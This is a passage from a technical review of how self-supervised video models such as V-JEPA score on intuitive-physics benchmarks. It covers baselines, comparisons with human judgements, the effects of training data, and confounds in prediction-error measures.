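| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 (2.4) | 54.3 (4.2) |
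| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | no significant gain | |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1 (2.9) | 52.5 (3.5) |
| InfLevel-lab | Gravity, solidity | no significant gain | |

Untrained networks are a better baseline than 50% because the two videos in a pair may differ in ways that have nothing to do with physics. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its features still change when the pixels change, so it may give higher scores to videos with more movement or larger objects. If a benchmark's impossible videos happen to have more of either, the network will beat 50%. On the support test, the untrained networks average 58.4% with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so some of them probably come close to 70%. On inertia, V-JEPA scores 62%, which is 12 points above 50% but about 8 points above the untrained networks' average.

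Some results in the table have stronger evidence than others. Garrido and colleagues made 14 comparisons and found nine significant gains. Seven of these would remain significant under a strict correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, but permanence and continuity on GRASP would not. Scores on IntPhys also vary across the five separately trained copies of the same model, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

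Support has the highest score, but the test may be easy for reasons unrelated to physics. *Back to the Features* gives results by concept for five models, and all five scored 100% on support, including one trained only on driving footage. GRASP's support test is also one of its five gravity tests. Without it, V-JEPA's gravity score would fall from 74.9% to about 69%, which is still well above what the untrained networks scored.

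Comparing V-JEPA with untrained networks cannot rule out shortcuts that it picked up in training. For example, V-JEPA may have learned how small patches of video usually move. An object that jumps across the screen breaks both these patterns and the laws of physics, and either could raise the prediction error. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate these explanations by flipping videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turning them upside down and playing them backwards. They say all three changes preserve the motion statistics. A mirrored video remains physically plausible, but an upside-down or backwards one does not if it involves gravity or momentum.

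On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones, as expected if the model has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, the benchmark where V-JEPA scores highest, surprise was higher for mirrored videos than for upside-down or reversed ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general understanding of physics. But IntPhys does not test gravity, and V-JEPA's near-perfect pairwise results there include changes that happen behind a screen, where no object visibly jumps. A preference for ordinary motion would not easily explain those results.

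### Comparison with people

Garrido and colleagues also submitted V-JEPA's scores to the private IntPhys test set, for which Riochet and colleagues had collected human judgements. Each of the 540 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated 40 videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). The table compares error rates (%) on single videos, where chance is 50%. V-JEPA's scores use the maximum surprise in each video.

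| Concept and setting | V-JEPA ViT-H | V-JEPA ViT-L | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, in view | 8.0 | 25.5 | 18 |
| Permanence, behind a screen | 28.1 | 47.8 | 30 |
| Shape, in view | 11.9 | 29.9 | 22 |
| Shape, behind a screen | 29.7 | 47.8 | 30 |
| Continuity, in view | 7.8 | 26.0 | 28 |
| Continuity, behind a screen | 43.9 | 49.0 | 47 |

The larger V-JEPA does better than people when the violation is in plain view, and about as well as people when a screen hides it. Both do worse on hidden violations, and both are close to chance on hidden breaks in continuity. The smaller V-JEPA is near chance on every kind of hidden event.

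The human scores are not an upper limit. Participants were paid a dollar and spent about seven minutes on their 40 videos. The instructions told them that some videos showed impossible events, but not what kind of event to look for. Riochet and colleagues attribute many of the errors to limited attention. When an object disappeared and came back behind screens, people presumably compared the number of objects at the beginning and end and missed what happened in between. Part of V-JEPA's advantage may come from processing every frame.

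V-JEPA matches people only on the three concepts in IntPhys. People do much better on the other two benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel. Participants in the GRASP study got about 80% right, compared with 66% for V-JEPA, although one of the inertia tests depended on a change of angle that they could not see. They also judged single videos, which is harder than comparing pairs as V-JEPA did, though the researchers took a majority vote of three people per video. On InfLevel, adults scored near 100% in exploratory tests by AI2, the institute that released the benchmark, and V-JEPA scored 62%.

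### What the training contributes

Garrido and colleagues then varied V-JEPA's training to see what its IntPhys performance depends on. The masking pattern mattered little. Hiding 90% of the patches at random, instead of large blocks, lowered video classification scores by about 20 points on average but IntPhys scores by only about 5. They take this as evidence that what matters is prediction in feature space, not a carefully designed task.

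The choice of videos made a much bigger difference. V-JEPA's original training set combines three sources, and Garrido and colleagues trained a separate ViT-L on each. The model trained on HowTo100M performed best. The one trained on Kinetics-710, ten-second clips of human activities, also scored above chance. The one trained on Something-Something-v2, short clips of people handling objects, scored almost at chance.

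This is surprising, since Something-Something is the source that focuses most on how objects move. Its smaller size does not seem to be the explanation. HowTo100M contains about 15 years of video, but when Garrido and colleagues cut it to 0.1% of its videos, or 128 hours, the model still scored over 70% on every IntPhys concept. Something-Something has at least that much footage, in about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each. Every model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video in training, so the one with 128 hours went through its videos about 2,000 times.

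In another test, the model trained on only the middle part of every HowTo100M video. This lowered accuracy more than dropping whole videos did, although the model still did well with 2% of the frames, or about 2,600 hours. Dropping videos reduces the variety of scenes, while shortening them reduces the variety of motion within each scene, so the model seems to gain more from following a scene for longer than from seeing more scenes.

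*Back to the Features* suggests another reason for the poor result with Something-Something. Its model, DINO-world, predicts the features of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. With its predictor trained only on Something-Something, DINO-world still scored 79.3% on IntPhys, compared with 90.6% when trained on a large collection of web videos. The Something-Something clips may therefore contain enough motion to learn from but too little visual variety for V-JEPA to learn good features at the same time. However, DINO-world's predictor is also about 50 times the size of V-JEPA's, so the two experiments differ in more than the encoder.

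Model size alone is a poor guide to how well a V-JEPA will do on these tests. Larger encoders tended to do better in Garrido and colleagues' experiments, but a model with 115 million parameters still exceeded 85%. Li and colleagues at Apple later reported results for three sizes of V-JEPA 2 trained on 3.6 million videos. The middle model scored highest on IntPhys, at 96.9%, compared with 76.6% for the smallest and 88.5% for the largest, but it scored lowest on GRASP, at 53.0%.

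### Solidity and collision

Garrido and colleagues describe V-JEPA's accuracy on solidity and collision as close to chance. They propose several explanations, but their experiments test only one, and only partly.

They consider the frame rate the main limitation. They sampled GRASP at 5 frames per second, so two balls can touch and separate in the 0.2 seconds between frames. Sampling more often shortens the span of video the model sees, since 16 frames at 25 per second cover only about two-thirds of a second. They tried higher rates when choosing their settings but give no separate results for collision, and they did not train a V-JEPA on faster video.

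Garrido and colleagues partly tested one explanation, short memory. V-JEPA processes a few seconds of video at a time, so in the InfLevel gravity and solidity scenes it cannot use the earlier view of the cup or cover. V-JEPA 2 has a similar limit, and Garrido told Quanta Magazine that its memory is "reminiscent of a goldfish". To remove the need for memory, Garrido and colleagues relabelled the InfLevel videos as if every cup had a bottom and every cover an intact back. V-JEPA's accuracy rose significantly, but so did that of VideoMAEv2 and the untrained networks. Relabelling had made the pairs unequal. In the gravity scenes, for instance, the impossible video now always showed an object bouncing on the table, which is hard to predict with or without a memory of the cup. The gain is therefore weak evidence that memory was the problem.

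A third suggestion is that contact between objects is rare in the training videos. The experiments with different training sets cannot test this, since Garrido and colleagues scored those models on IntPhys, which has no solidity or collision scenes. *Time-JEPA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that more footage of robots handling objects is not enough for the model to learn about collisions. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on videos of driving, robot manipulation and human movement, and its accuracy on GRASP's collision test rose only from 0% to 1.6%. When they also trained it to predict physical measurements such as speeds and joint positions, accuracy reached 10.9%.

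Garrido and colleagues also suggest that a model may need a hierarchy of more abstract features, or may need to act on objects itself, to learn how objects interact, but they tested neither idea.

Other runs on the GRASP videos give different results for solidity. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent. *Back to the Features* lists the 16 tests separately, so its column shows the average of each concept's tests. For colour constancy, these are the two tests that GRASP labels "unchangeableness".

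| GRASP concept | V-JEPA ViT-L (Garrido and colleagues) | V-JEPA ViT-H (*Back to the Features*) | V-JEPA 2.1 (*Time-JEPA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Object permanence | 70.7 | 89.8 | 56.5 |
| Gravity | 74.9 | 73.1 | 42.5 |
| Continuity | 65.0 | 73.8 | 55.1 |
| Inertia | 62.0 | 63.9 | 36.3 |
| Solidity | no significant gain | 84.8 | 82.4 |
| Colour constancy | no significant gain | 80.1 | 32.4 |
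| Collision | no significant gain | 28.9 | 0.0 |

The models and settings differ between columns, and *Time-JEPA* used two context frames throughout instead of searching for the best context length. Even so, solidity scores are above 80% in both later studies. This need not contradict Garrido and colleagues, who tested whether V-JEPA beats untrained networks. Neither later study reports an untrained baseline, and if untrained networks also do well on these scenes, a high score may not reflect any gain from training. Both of GRASP's solidity tests also count as continuity tests, like the ball-and-barrier test, so a model could get them right without having learned that solid objects block each other.

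The collision scores are too low to be due to chance. Random guessing would get about 64 of the 128 pairs right, but V-JEPA 2.1 got none, consistently producing more surprise for the possible video. This is probably because the struck object stays still in the impossible video, and a still object is easier to predict than one that starts to roll. A model that has learned something about collisions could still fail this test if that difference in predictability affects surprise more than the violation does. V-JEPA 2.1's overall average of 50.7% looks like guessing, but it includes 100% on support and 0% on collision.

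InfLevel-lab doesn't settle the question either. *Back to the Features* reports that every model scored between 49% and 53% on the benchmark's solidity and gravity scenes, as expected if none of them could use the earlier view of the cover or cup. So for V-JEPA, InfLevel-lab depends on information outside the model's memory, while the other benchmark mixes solidity with continuity.

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is an average over permanence, shape constancy and continuity, and none of the benchmark's scenes requires the model to predict that one object will stop another. A model could get the same score and still fail the drawbridge test for infants if it predicted that the hidden box would continue to exist but that the screen would pass through it.

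## Harder scenes, infant-view video and other training recipes

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on IntPhys, whose scenes have plain objects and a fixed camera. In June 2025, Bordes and colleagues at Meta released a harder successor, IntPhys 2, which shows similar violations of physics in photorealistic settings. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 both scored below 60% on it.

### How IntPhys 2 works

The benchmark covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (an object keeps its shape and appearance). As in the first IntPhys, each scene comes as a set of four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick blocks the path, the ball should hit it and change course, so the impossible video shows the ball carrying straight on. When there is no brick, the impossible video shows the ball changing course. To pick out the impossible videos, a model has to use both the ball's path and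 whether the brick is there.

Bordes and colleagues built the benchmark around occlusion. In the fixed-camera scenes, something moves in front of the object, such as a rotating cup, a hot-air balloon or a sheet of fabric. In many of the other scenes, the camera moves away or passes behind a wall, then comes back. They consider this more natural than the screens in IntPhys, which they think lowered people's scores by looking artificial.

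The main set has 253 scenes at three levels of difficulty. They make up 506 pairs, each with one possible and one impossible video. The easy scenes show brightly coloured spheres and cubes on a tiled floor under an open sky. The medium ones have varied backgrounds and textured shapes. The hard ones show realistic objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units in busy surroundings, sometimes with leaves moving in front of the camera. Another 86 scenes, similar to the hard ones, form a held-out set whose answers Meta does not publish.

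### The original scores

The table gives accuracy in percent. On the main set, each model's figure is its best run for that column. The held-out figures come from a single run.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (ViT-H) | 52.0 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-H) | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 46.0 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
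| COSMOS | 46.0 | 52.0 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.0 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 |

People and language models judged one video at a time, while the first four models compared the two videos in a pair, which is easier. Those four were closer to chance on single videos. The human result is a majority vote of three people per video, who had first watched ten plausible videos to get used to the simulator. The language models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is weak evidence about current ones.

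V-JEPA 2 got 97 of the 172 held-out pairs right. This score is the fairest measure of the model because Bordes and colleagues had already fixed the settings. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the score is weak evidence that V-JEPA 2 beats chance. V-JEPA 2 got only five more pairs right than VideoMAEv2, although it had led by 28 points on the first IntPhys.

The next table splits the main set by principle, with the fixed-camera score before the slash and the moving-camera score after it.

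| | Permanence | Immutability | Continuity | Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 63 / 68 | 52 / 56 | 50 / 57 | 50 / 52 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 60 / 57 | 56 / 59 | 58 / 75 | 46 / 59 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 63 / 50 | 55 / 54 | 65 / 54 | 48 / 60 |
| COSMOS | 52 / 41 | 51 / 48 | 54 / 50 | 48 / 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 / 59 | 60 / 64 | 55 / 55 | 56 / 56 |
| People | 100 / 99 | 97 / 90 | 99 / 94 | 96 / 95 |

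Each of the predictors' scores is the best of several runs on roughly 50 to 95 pairs, so most of the variation in this table could be noise. The most likely exception is V-JEPA 2's 75% (51 of 68 pairs) on continuity with a moving camera, which is hard to explain by luck even after a search over settings. But V-JEPA 2 scored only 57% on permanence in the same types of moving-camera scene, so the 75% may reflect something narrower than a grasp of continuity.

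### Scores published in 2026

In *PhiZero*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 56.3% on the main set. Their model turns the changes in a video into a sequence of discrete symbols, and a second network estimates how probable each sequence is. In each pair, they count the video with the more probable sequence as the possible one. Their comparison table includes V-JEPA but leaves out V-JEPA 2, which scored higher, at 57.5%.

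*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score, 93.3%. The method runs each frame through a network trained only on still images, which turns the video into a path through feature space. It then measures how unevenly the path moves and bends, and labels the video with the rougher path in each pair impossible. The 93.3% comes from combining four such networks, which individually score between 58.8% and 61.7%.

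That combined figure is hard to accept as a detection score. Under the stated rule, the answer for each pair comes from the most confident network, but choosing among four networks that are each right about 60% of the time should not come close to 93%. The figure looks more like the share of pairs that at least one of the four gets right, which would be about 98% if their errors were independent. VOneNet's scores are also doubtful, because its overall score is the best at 61.7%, but its scores at the three difficulty levels range from 50.0% to 52.9% and cannot average to 61.7%. The scores for CORnet-S are roughly consistent with its overall 61.1%.

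If the CORnet-S result holds up, a network that processes one still image at a time does slightly better on IntPhys 2 than V-JEPA 2's prediction error. Internò and colleagues do not claim that such networks represent physics, and they note that their measures give the same result when a video plays backwards. A network can therefore score around 60% on this benchmark without modelling how objects behave. Linear probes that Hristov and colleagues trained with labels on V-JEPA 2's features also reach only about 58%.

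### Why scores fall from IntPhys to IntPhys 2

Camera motion does not explain the drop. Averaged over the four principles, V-JEPA 2 scores about 55% with a fixed camera and 62% with a moving one, and V-JEPA also does slightly better when the camera moves. Clutter doesn't seem to explain it either, since both models score lowest on the easy scenes, although there are only about 50 easy pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, scores ten points lower on hard scenes than on easy ones.

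Limited memory is a more plausible explanation. The videos in IntPhys 2 last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than those in earlier benchmarks. V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at 6 frames per second, which cover less than three seconds of video. Bordes and colleagues say this makes most of the scenes impossible for it, because the last frames showing the object have left the window by the time it should reappear. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds. It also had the highest overall score among the predictors, as one would expect if memory matters, but it is a different model trained on far more data.

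A longer context may not be enough. Bordes and colleagues tested V-JEPA on a simple scene in which a ball goes behind an object, giving it every tenth frame so that its context reached back almost 200 frames. The model's surprise rose when the ball entered and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. The ball was within the context, so the model either failed to use that information or performed poorly on frames spaced farther apart than those it was trained on.

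The change of benchmark may also have removed shortcuts. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes IntPhys 2 as a response to benchmarks that models can partly solve from appearance, generic motion or quirks of the dataset. IntPhys 2 keeps the existing four-video design but uses several kinds of scene for each principle. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* adds that rendering the videos directly in a simulator avoids false cues from stitching clips together. Neither paper tests whether V-JEPA relied on such cues in IntPhys, but if it did, part of its 98% score does not reflect knowledge of physics.

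Measurement noise could also matter. On IntPhys, tiny differences in V-JEPA's surprise are enough to identify the impossible video because the paired videos match so closely. Two renderings of one IntPhys 2 scene can differ in the clouds or in compression. Bordes and colleagues found these effects minor compared with the rise and fall of surprise over a video. But the difference in surprise between paired videos is much smaller than that rise and fall, so a model could respond correctly to the violation and still get the pair wrong.

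Bordes and colleagues changed the original evaluation procedure so that long windows would not skip early events. V-JEPA scores about the same with the old version (53.0%) as with the new one (53.8%), so the evaluation method does not explain its low score. To separate memory from the other explanations, researchers would need to test the same photorealistic scenes with shorter occlusions.

### Training on video from children's head cameras

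Most of V-JEPA's training videos come from the internet, and few resemble what a baby sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues at New York University trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children. The children wore the cameras at home for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

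The model has 215 million parameters. Because the dataset is small, training ran for 12,000 steps instead of 60,000 and stopped early if the model began to overfit. The model was compared with three other models on the 506 main pairs of IntPhys 2, using mean surprise and the best context length.

| Model | Training video | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53 |
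| V-JEPA (ViT-L) | HowTo100M, 128 hours | 54 |
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-H) | 22 million videos and images, over 1.73 million hours | 52 |

Su and colleagues say SAYCam is 0.01% the size of V-JEPA 2's training data, though the hours they report give about 0.03%. By either figure, training on thousands of times more video brought no clear gain. Neither did using video from a child's view instead of tutorials, or VideoMAE instead of V-JEPA. They conclude that more video, or different video, may not be enough for current architectures to learn intuitive physics. They suggest adding a record of the child's own movements, since children may learn physics partly by relating what they do to what they see.

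The experiment gives this conclusion little support, because IntPhys 2 is too hard to separate the models. Random guessing on 506 pairs would usually score between 46% and 54%, and all four results fall in that range. The HowTo100M model in the table scored over 70% on every concept in the first IntPhys, so that benchmark could have shown whether models learn less from SAYCam than from tutorials, but Su and colleagues report only IntPhys 2. Settings also matter, since Bordes and colleagues got 57.5% from a V-JEPA 2 of the same size.

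SAYCam also covers little of childhood. Its 472 hours, spread over three children, add up to about six weeks at 11 waking hours a day. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a larger dataset of this kind might give better results. The recordings begin at six months, when infants already look longer at the drawbridge event, so they leave out the months in which infants would have had to learn what that experiment tests.

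No model in the study was trained on movement data, so the study doesn't test the proposal to add it. *Time-JEPA*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, offers a partial test. Fine-tuning V-JEPA 2.1 on more video raised its average GRASP score from 50.7% to 55.6%, and also training it to predict physical measurements raised the score to 57.8%. Its object permanence score rose from 56.5% to 65.9% with more video, and to 70.1% with the measurements added. More than two-thirds of the overall gain came from video alone.

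### A frozen target encoder

In September 2025, Li and colleagues at Apple released SALT (static-teacher asymmetric latent training), which replaces V-JEPA's moving-average target encoder with a frozen one trained to predict pixels.

For a fair comparison, SALT and V-JEPA 2 were trained on the same 3.6 million videos for the same total number of steps. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, with V-JEPA 2 before the slash and SALT after it.

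| Encoder size | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (86 million parameters) | 76.6 / 72.4 | 56.1 / 56.4 | 52.4 / 54.9 | 61.7 / 61.2 |
| ViT-L (303 million) | 96.9 / 90.6 | 53.0 / 53.5 | 57.4 / 54.2 | 69.1 / 66.1 |
| ViT-H (632 million) | 88.5 / 95.8 | 65.1 / 58.0 | 60.0 / 58.2 | 71.2 / 70.7 |

Neither method is consistently better. The gaps on IntPhys are four to seven points, about as much as scores typically varied among Garrido and colleagues' five copies of a single V-JEPA model. SALT's scores show that a model can do well on IntPhys without a moving-average target, even when its target encoder learned only from pixels.

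SALT is clearly better at recognising actions. With an attentive probe on Something-Something-v2, its ViT-L scores 74.9%, compared with 68.2% for V-JEPA 2 trained on the same videos. But the same SALT model averages three points lower on physics, so a better score on a motion benchmark does not guarantee a better surprise score.

Garrido and colleagues had already found that the masking pattern matters little, and DINO-world does well with a frozen image encoder as its target. All of these models predict features, so feature prediction is the obvious candidate for the part of the recipe that matters. SALT does not settle this, because its table of physics scores omits the pixel-trained target encoder. Comparing that encoder with the model trained to predict its features would have shown how much feature prediction adds.

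Bordes and colleagues found that COSMOS scored at chance on IntPhys when they measured its error in pixels, but about 85% when they measured it in the model's compressed code. So a model can predict the right event and still fail the test if researchers measure its error in pixels, where small differences in texture or position can outweigh a missing ball. This may account for part of VideoMAEv2's low score, since its surprise is also measured as pixel error. Running its predicted frames and the actual frames through a frozen encoder and comparing their features would show how much.

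### Whether core knowledge has to be built in

Garrido and colleagues present V-JEPA as a challenge to the core-knowledge hypothesis. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. V-JEPA starts with no knowledge of objects.
2. It learns from natural video by a general method.
3. After training, its predictions respect principles such as object permanence and continuity.
4. Therefore a learner can acquire these principles from experience, and they need not be hardwired.

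The data experiments support the first step well. Untrained networks score barely above chance on IntPhys, so the knowledge is not already present in the architecture. V-JEPA does get some structure from its design, through the position attached to each token, the two-frame tubelets and the masks that hide a region for a whole clip. But none of this structure is specific to objects, and it falls far short of what Spelke means by a core system.

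The training data is less natural than the term "natural video" suggests. The best results came from HowTo100M, in which people film and edit tutorials so that viewers can follow what happens to an object. These people already know what objects are, and they use some of that knowledge when they point the camera. V-JEPA learned far less from Something-Something-v2, so the choice of footage matters. The 128-hour model also trained on the same videos many times, whereas an infant sees each event once. Its result shows that a small variety of footage can be enough, but does not show whether a model could learn from as little experience as an infant has.

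V-JEPA's predictions are consistent with the principles on matched pairs in IntPhys, but mostly not in IntPhys 2. This suggests that V-JEPA learned something narrower than a principle that applies to any object in any scene. It doesn't show that V-JEPA is worse at intuitive physics than a five-month-old, because the infant experiments also used simple displays and the people who scored 96% on IntPhys 2 were not infants.

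Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only part of Spelke and Kinzler's core system for objects. V-JEPA does best on tests of whether objects persist and move along unbroken paths. Its results on solidity are mixed, it does badly on collisions, and none of these benchmarks tests cohesion directly.

The SAYCam result is no better as evidence for innate knowledge. V-JEPA 2 failed the same test after training on thousands of times more video, so the cause may be its memory or how researchers measure surprise, rather than a lack of built-in principles. It would be more informative to train a model on what infants see in their first five months and then give it the tests that five-month-olds pass.

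## What raises prediction error besides impossible physics

Surprise is a prediction error, so it measures how hard a stretch of video is to predict. An impossible event can raise it, but so can fast motion, an odd colour or a scene unlike the training videos. Some impossible events are easy to predict, such as a struck ball that stays where it is. Surprise is evidence about physics only if the experimenter has ruled out the other causes. In November 2026, Hristov and colleagues tested several of these causes, mostly on V-JEPA 2.

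### A ball over a platform or an opening

In their main experiment, a simulated ball drops toward a small platform that is either solid or has an opening under the ball. The ball then either stops at the height of the platform or falls to a lower one. Only stopping over the opening and falling through the solid platform are impossible.

Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 versions with different ball sizes, colours, positions and camera angles, and scored them with ViT-g, the largest V-JEPA 2 model. The encoder received only the first second of each clip, stopping about a fifth of a second before the ball reaches the platform. The predictor then predicted the remaining three seconds. The last column of the table gives the average error on the impossible clips minus the average error on the possible ones.

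| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error | −0.0067 |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error | +0.0069 |

The average prediction error is higher when the ball stops than when it passes straight through, both at the opening and at the solid platform. This is correct at the opening, where nothing holds the ball up, but wrong at the platform, which should stop the ball.

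The two differences are almost equal in size, and a little algebra shows what that implies. Suppose that stopping adds an amount $s$ to the error and that impossibility adds an amount $v$. The impossible clip is the falling one on the solid platform and the stopping one over the opening, so

$$
v-s=-0.0067,\qquad v+s=+0.0069
$$

This gives $s=0.0068$ and $v=0.0001$. Nearly all of the difference comes from what the ball does rather than whether that is possible. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and ignores the different shadows and occlusion in the two settings. But the result is much the same when all the clips have shifted colours, where $v$ is slightly below zero.

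Within each setting, the two clips are identical until the context ends, so the predictor makes the same prediction for both. On average, that prediction was closer to the falling ball, with or without a platform in the way. The predictor may continue the fall regardless of the platform, or the features of a ball at rest halfway down may be harder to match for some unrelated reason. The amount of motion cannot explain the difference, since the falling ball moves more but produces less error.

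The result may not hold for every V-JEPA 2 model, since Xie and Alanwar found that ViT-g did far worse than ViT-H on the first IntPhys benchmark. Hristov and colleagues did not run the platform test on ViT-H, and they used only one kind of scene.

### One threshold for every clip

A system that monitors ordinary video needs a rule for single clips, such as raising an alarm whenever surprise passes a fixed level. Hristov and colleagues chose the level that worked best on 24 other versions of the scene and applied it unchanged to the 256. The table gives the results in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of impossible clips that the rule flags and the share of possible clips that it lets through. Chance is 50%.

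| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100.0 | 45.7 | 27.1 |
| Opening | 37.9 | 0.8 | 80.7 |
| Both | 69.0 | 23.2 | 53.9 |

The rule flags every clip in which the ball lands normally on the solid platform. Its overall accuracy of 53.9% (95% interval 52.1% to 55.8%) is above chance only because good results over the opening slightly outweigh very bad ones on the platform. Another threshold would not fix this, because on the platform possible clips usually have higher error than impossible ones. In a random pair of one impossible and one possible clip, the impossible one has the higher error 88% of the time over the opening but only 8% of the time on the platform.

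### Still frames and changed colours

Hristov and colleagues ran further checks on 192 videos from Physion++, a collection of simulated interactions such as collisions and falling dominoes. They used the smaller ViT-L and cut each video into windows of 16 frames. They made three frozen versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame 16 times.

The frozen versions had higher error on average than the original videos. In a typical video, about 84% of the windows scored no higher than the average of their frozen versions. This is odd if error measures physical surprise, because nothing happens in a frozen clip. The clips may be hard to predict because they are unusual, since ordinary video rarely contains 16 identical frames. Some frozen frames presumably show an object hanging in mid-air, which is impossible, but that probably doesn't explain a rise in most windows.

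Prediction error also tends to rise with motion. In an earlier check on ten videos, the amount of change between frames in a window had a correlation of 0.60 with error, so motion accounts for about a third of the variation in error between windows. But six of the ten videos also contained a high-error window in which almost nothing moved, so correcting for motion alone would leave many misleading peaks.

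Changing the colour or brightness of a video can lower the error without changing what the objects do. Shifting the hues of a whole window by about 30 degrees on the colour wheel lowered the average error by 0.0031, and darkening the pixels by a fifth lowered it by 0.0027.

These Physion++ results come from the code that lets later frames leak into the prediction, so they might differ if the model predicted from earlier frames alone. The platform test does not have this leak.

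Colour may sometimes affect error because it is useful for prediction. Hristov and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel, an action-conditioned joint-embedding model, on PushT, a simulated task in which a blue agent pushes a grey block. They recoloured the block in the last frame only, either in the agent's blue or in an orange that changed the pixels by the same amount. Blue gave the higher error in 233 of 256 episodes, so the size of a visual change is not enough to predict its effect on the error. Colour shows which object is the agent in this task, which could help a model predict what will move, but the experiment doesn't show whether LeWorldModel uses colour in this way.

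### What the features contain and what the error responds to

A poor surprise score could mean that the encoder had lost the physical information. To check, Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen features from 57 IntPhys 2 scenes and tested them on scenes left out of training. One probe classified videos as possible or impossible. Another classified them by which of four colour treatments they had received: none, a hue shift, darkening, or recoloured objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

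| Features | Possible or impossible (chance 50%) | Colour treatment (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-g) | 57.9 | 97.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 49.2 | 95.3 |
| Simple pixel statistics | 50.0 | 79.1 |

V-JEPA 2's features contain some information about whether an event is possible, and the other two sets of features show no sign of it. The advantage is modest, and on videos with their original colours, V-JEPA 2's score of 54.8% is only 3.1 points above that of pixel statistics, which is within the margin of error. The two columns do not measure how much colour and how much physics the features hold, because a filter over a whole clip is easy to detect even from average pixel values.

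Hristov and colleagues then measured how far each kind of change moves the features, relative to the typical distance between two unrelated videos. A 90-degree hue shift moves V-JEPA 2's features by 57% of that distance in the first layer they examined and 8% in the last. Replacing a possible video with its matched impossible version moves them by 0.7% in the first layer and 2.1% in the last. The encoder therefore shrinks differences in colour and enlarges differences in physics, but the hue shift still moves the final features about four times as far. The comparison favours colour because a hue shift alters every patch of the video, while a physical violation may alter only a few.

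Recolouring and physical changes also become easier to tell apart by the last layer. Hristov and colleagues found the four directions in feature space that best capture the effects of recolouring, then measured how much of the physical change lies along them. The share falls from 40% in the first layer to 6% in the last. Four random directions would capture about 0.3%, so some overlap remains.

None of this explains much about the prediction error. For the platform clips, Hristov and colleagues tried to predict the difference in error between the impossible and the possible clip. A regression on the experimental conditions and simple visual statistics explained 77.1% of the variation. Adding distances between the final features raised this to 77.4%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. So an encoder can organize physical information fairly well while its prediction error depends mostly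 on other things. But the probes and the error test used different videos. The researchers would have to train a probe on the platform clips to show that the features encode the violation but the error does not reflect it.

### Ordinary motion, local errors and magic tricks

Hu and colleagues flipped and reversed videos to test whether V-JEPA responds to physics or to unusual motion. On IntPhys, its prediction error rose for mirrored videos, so something other than physics must have contributed.

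Flipping the videos does not fully separate the two explanations. Turning a video upside down keeps the amount of motion the same but reverses its direction, and in natural video things speed up downward far more often than upward. A model that had learned only this regularity would react to upside-down videos just as V-JEPA does on GRASP. Whether learning this regularity counts as knowledge of gravity depends on how far it carries over to new situations, such as a ball that meets a platform.

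Another approach is to check where in the picture the error arises. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and moments at which the possible and impossible videos in a pair differ. They compared the usual score, averaged over all predicted patches, with one that counts only the marked patches. They tested four V-JEPA models: V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, the model trained on SAYCam, and one they had trained on BabyView, another set of head-camera videos from young children.

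Early in the BabyView model's training, the usual score and the error at the violation itself disagreed on 28.7% of the 150 pairs in Physical Concepts, a set of simulated videos. Of the 66 pairs that the usual score got right, 19 had no higher error at the violation. However, each score got fewer than half of the pairs right at that stage, and agreement between them was near its lowest. By the end of training, they disagreed on only about 11% of pairs.

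Among the released models, the SAYCam model fell on continuity from about 80% with the usual score to 54% with the local one, so most of its apparent success came from error elsewhere in the picture. V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models had a higher error at the marked patches for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this is because an object moves there only in the possible video, but they have not tested this.

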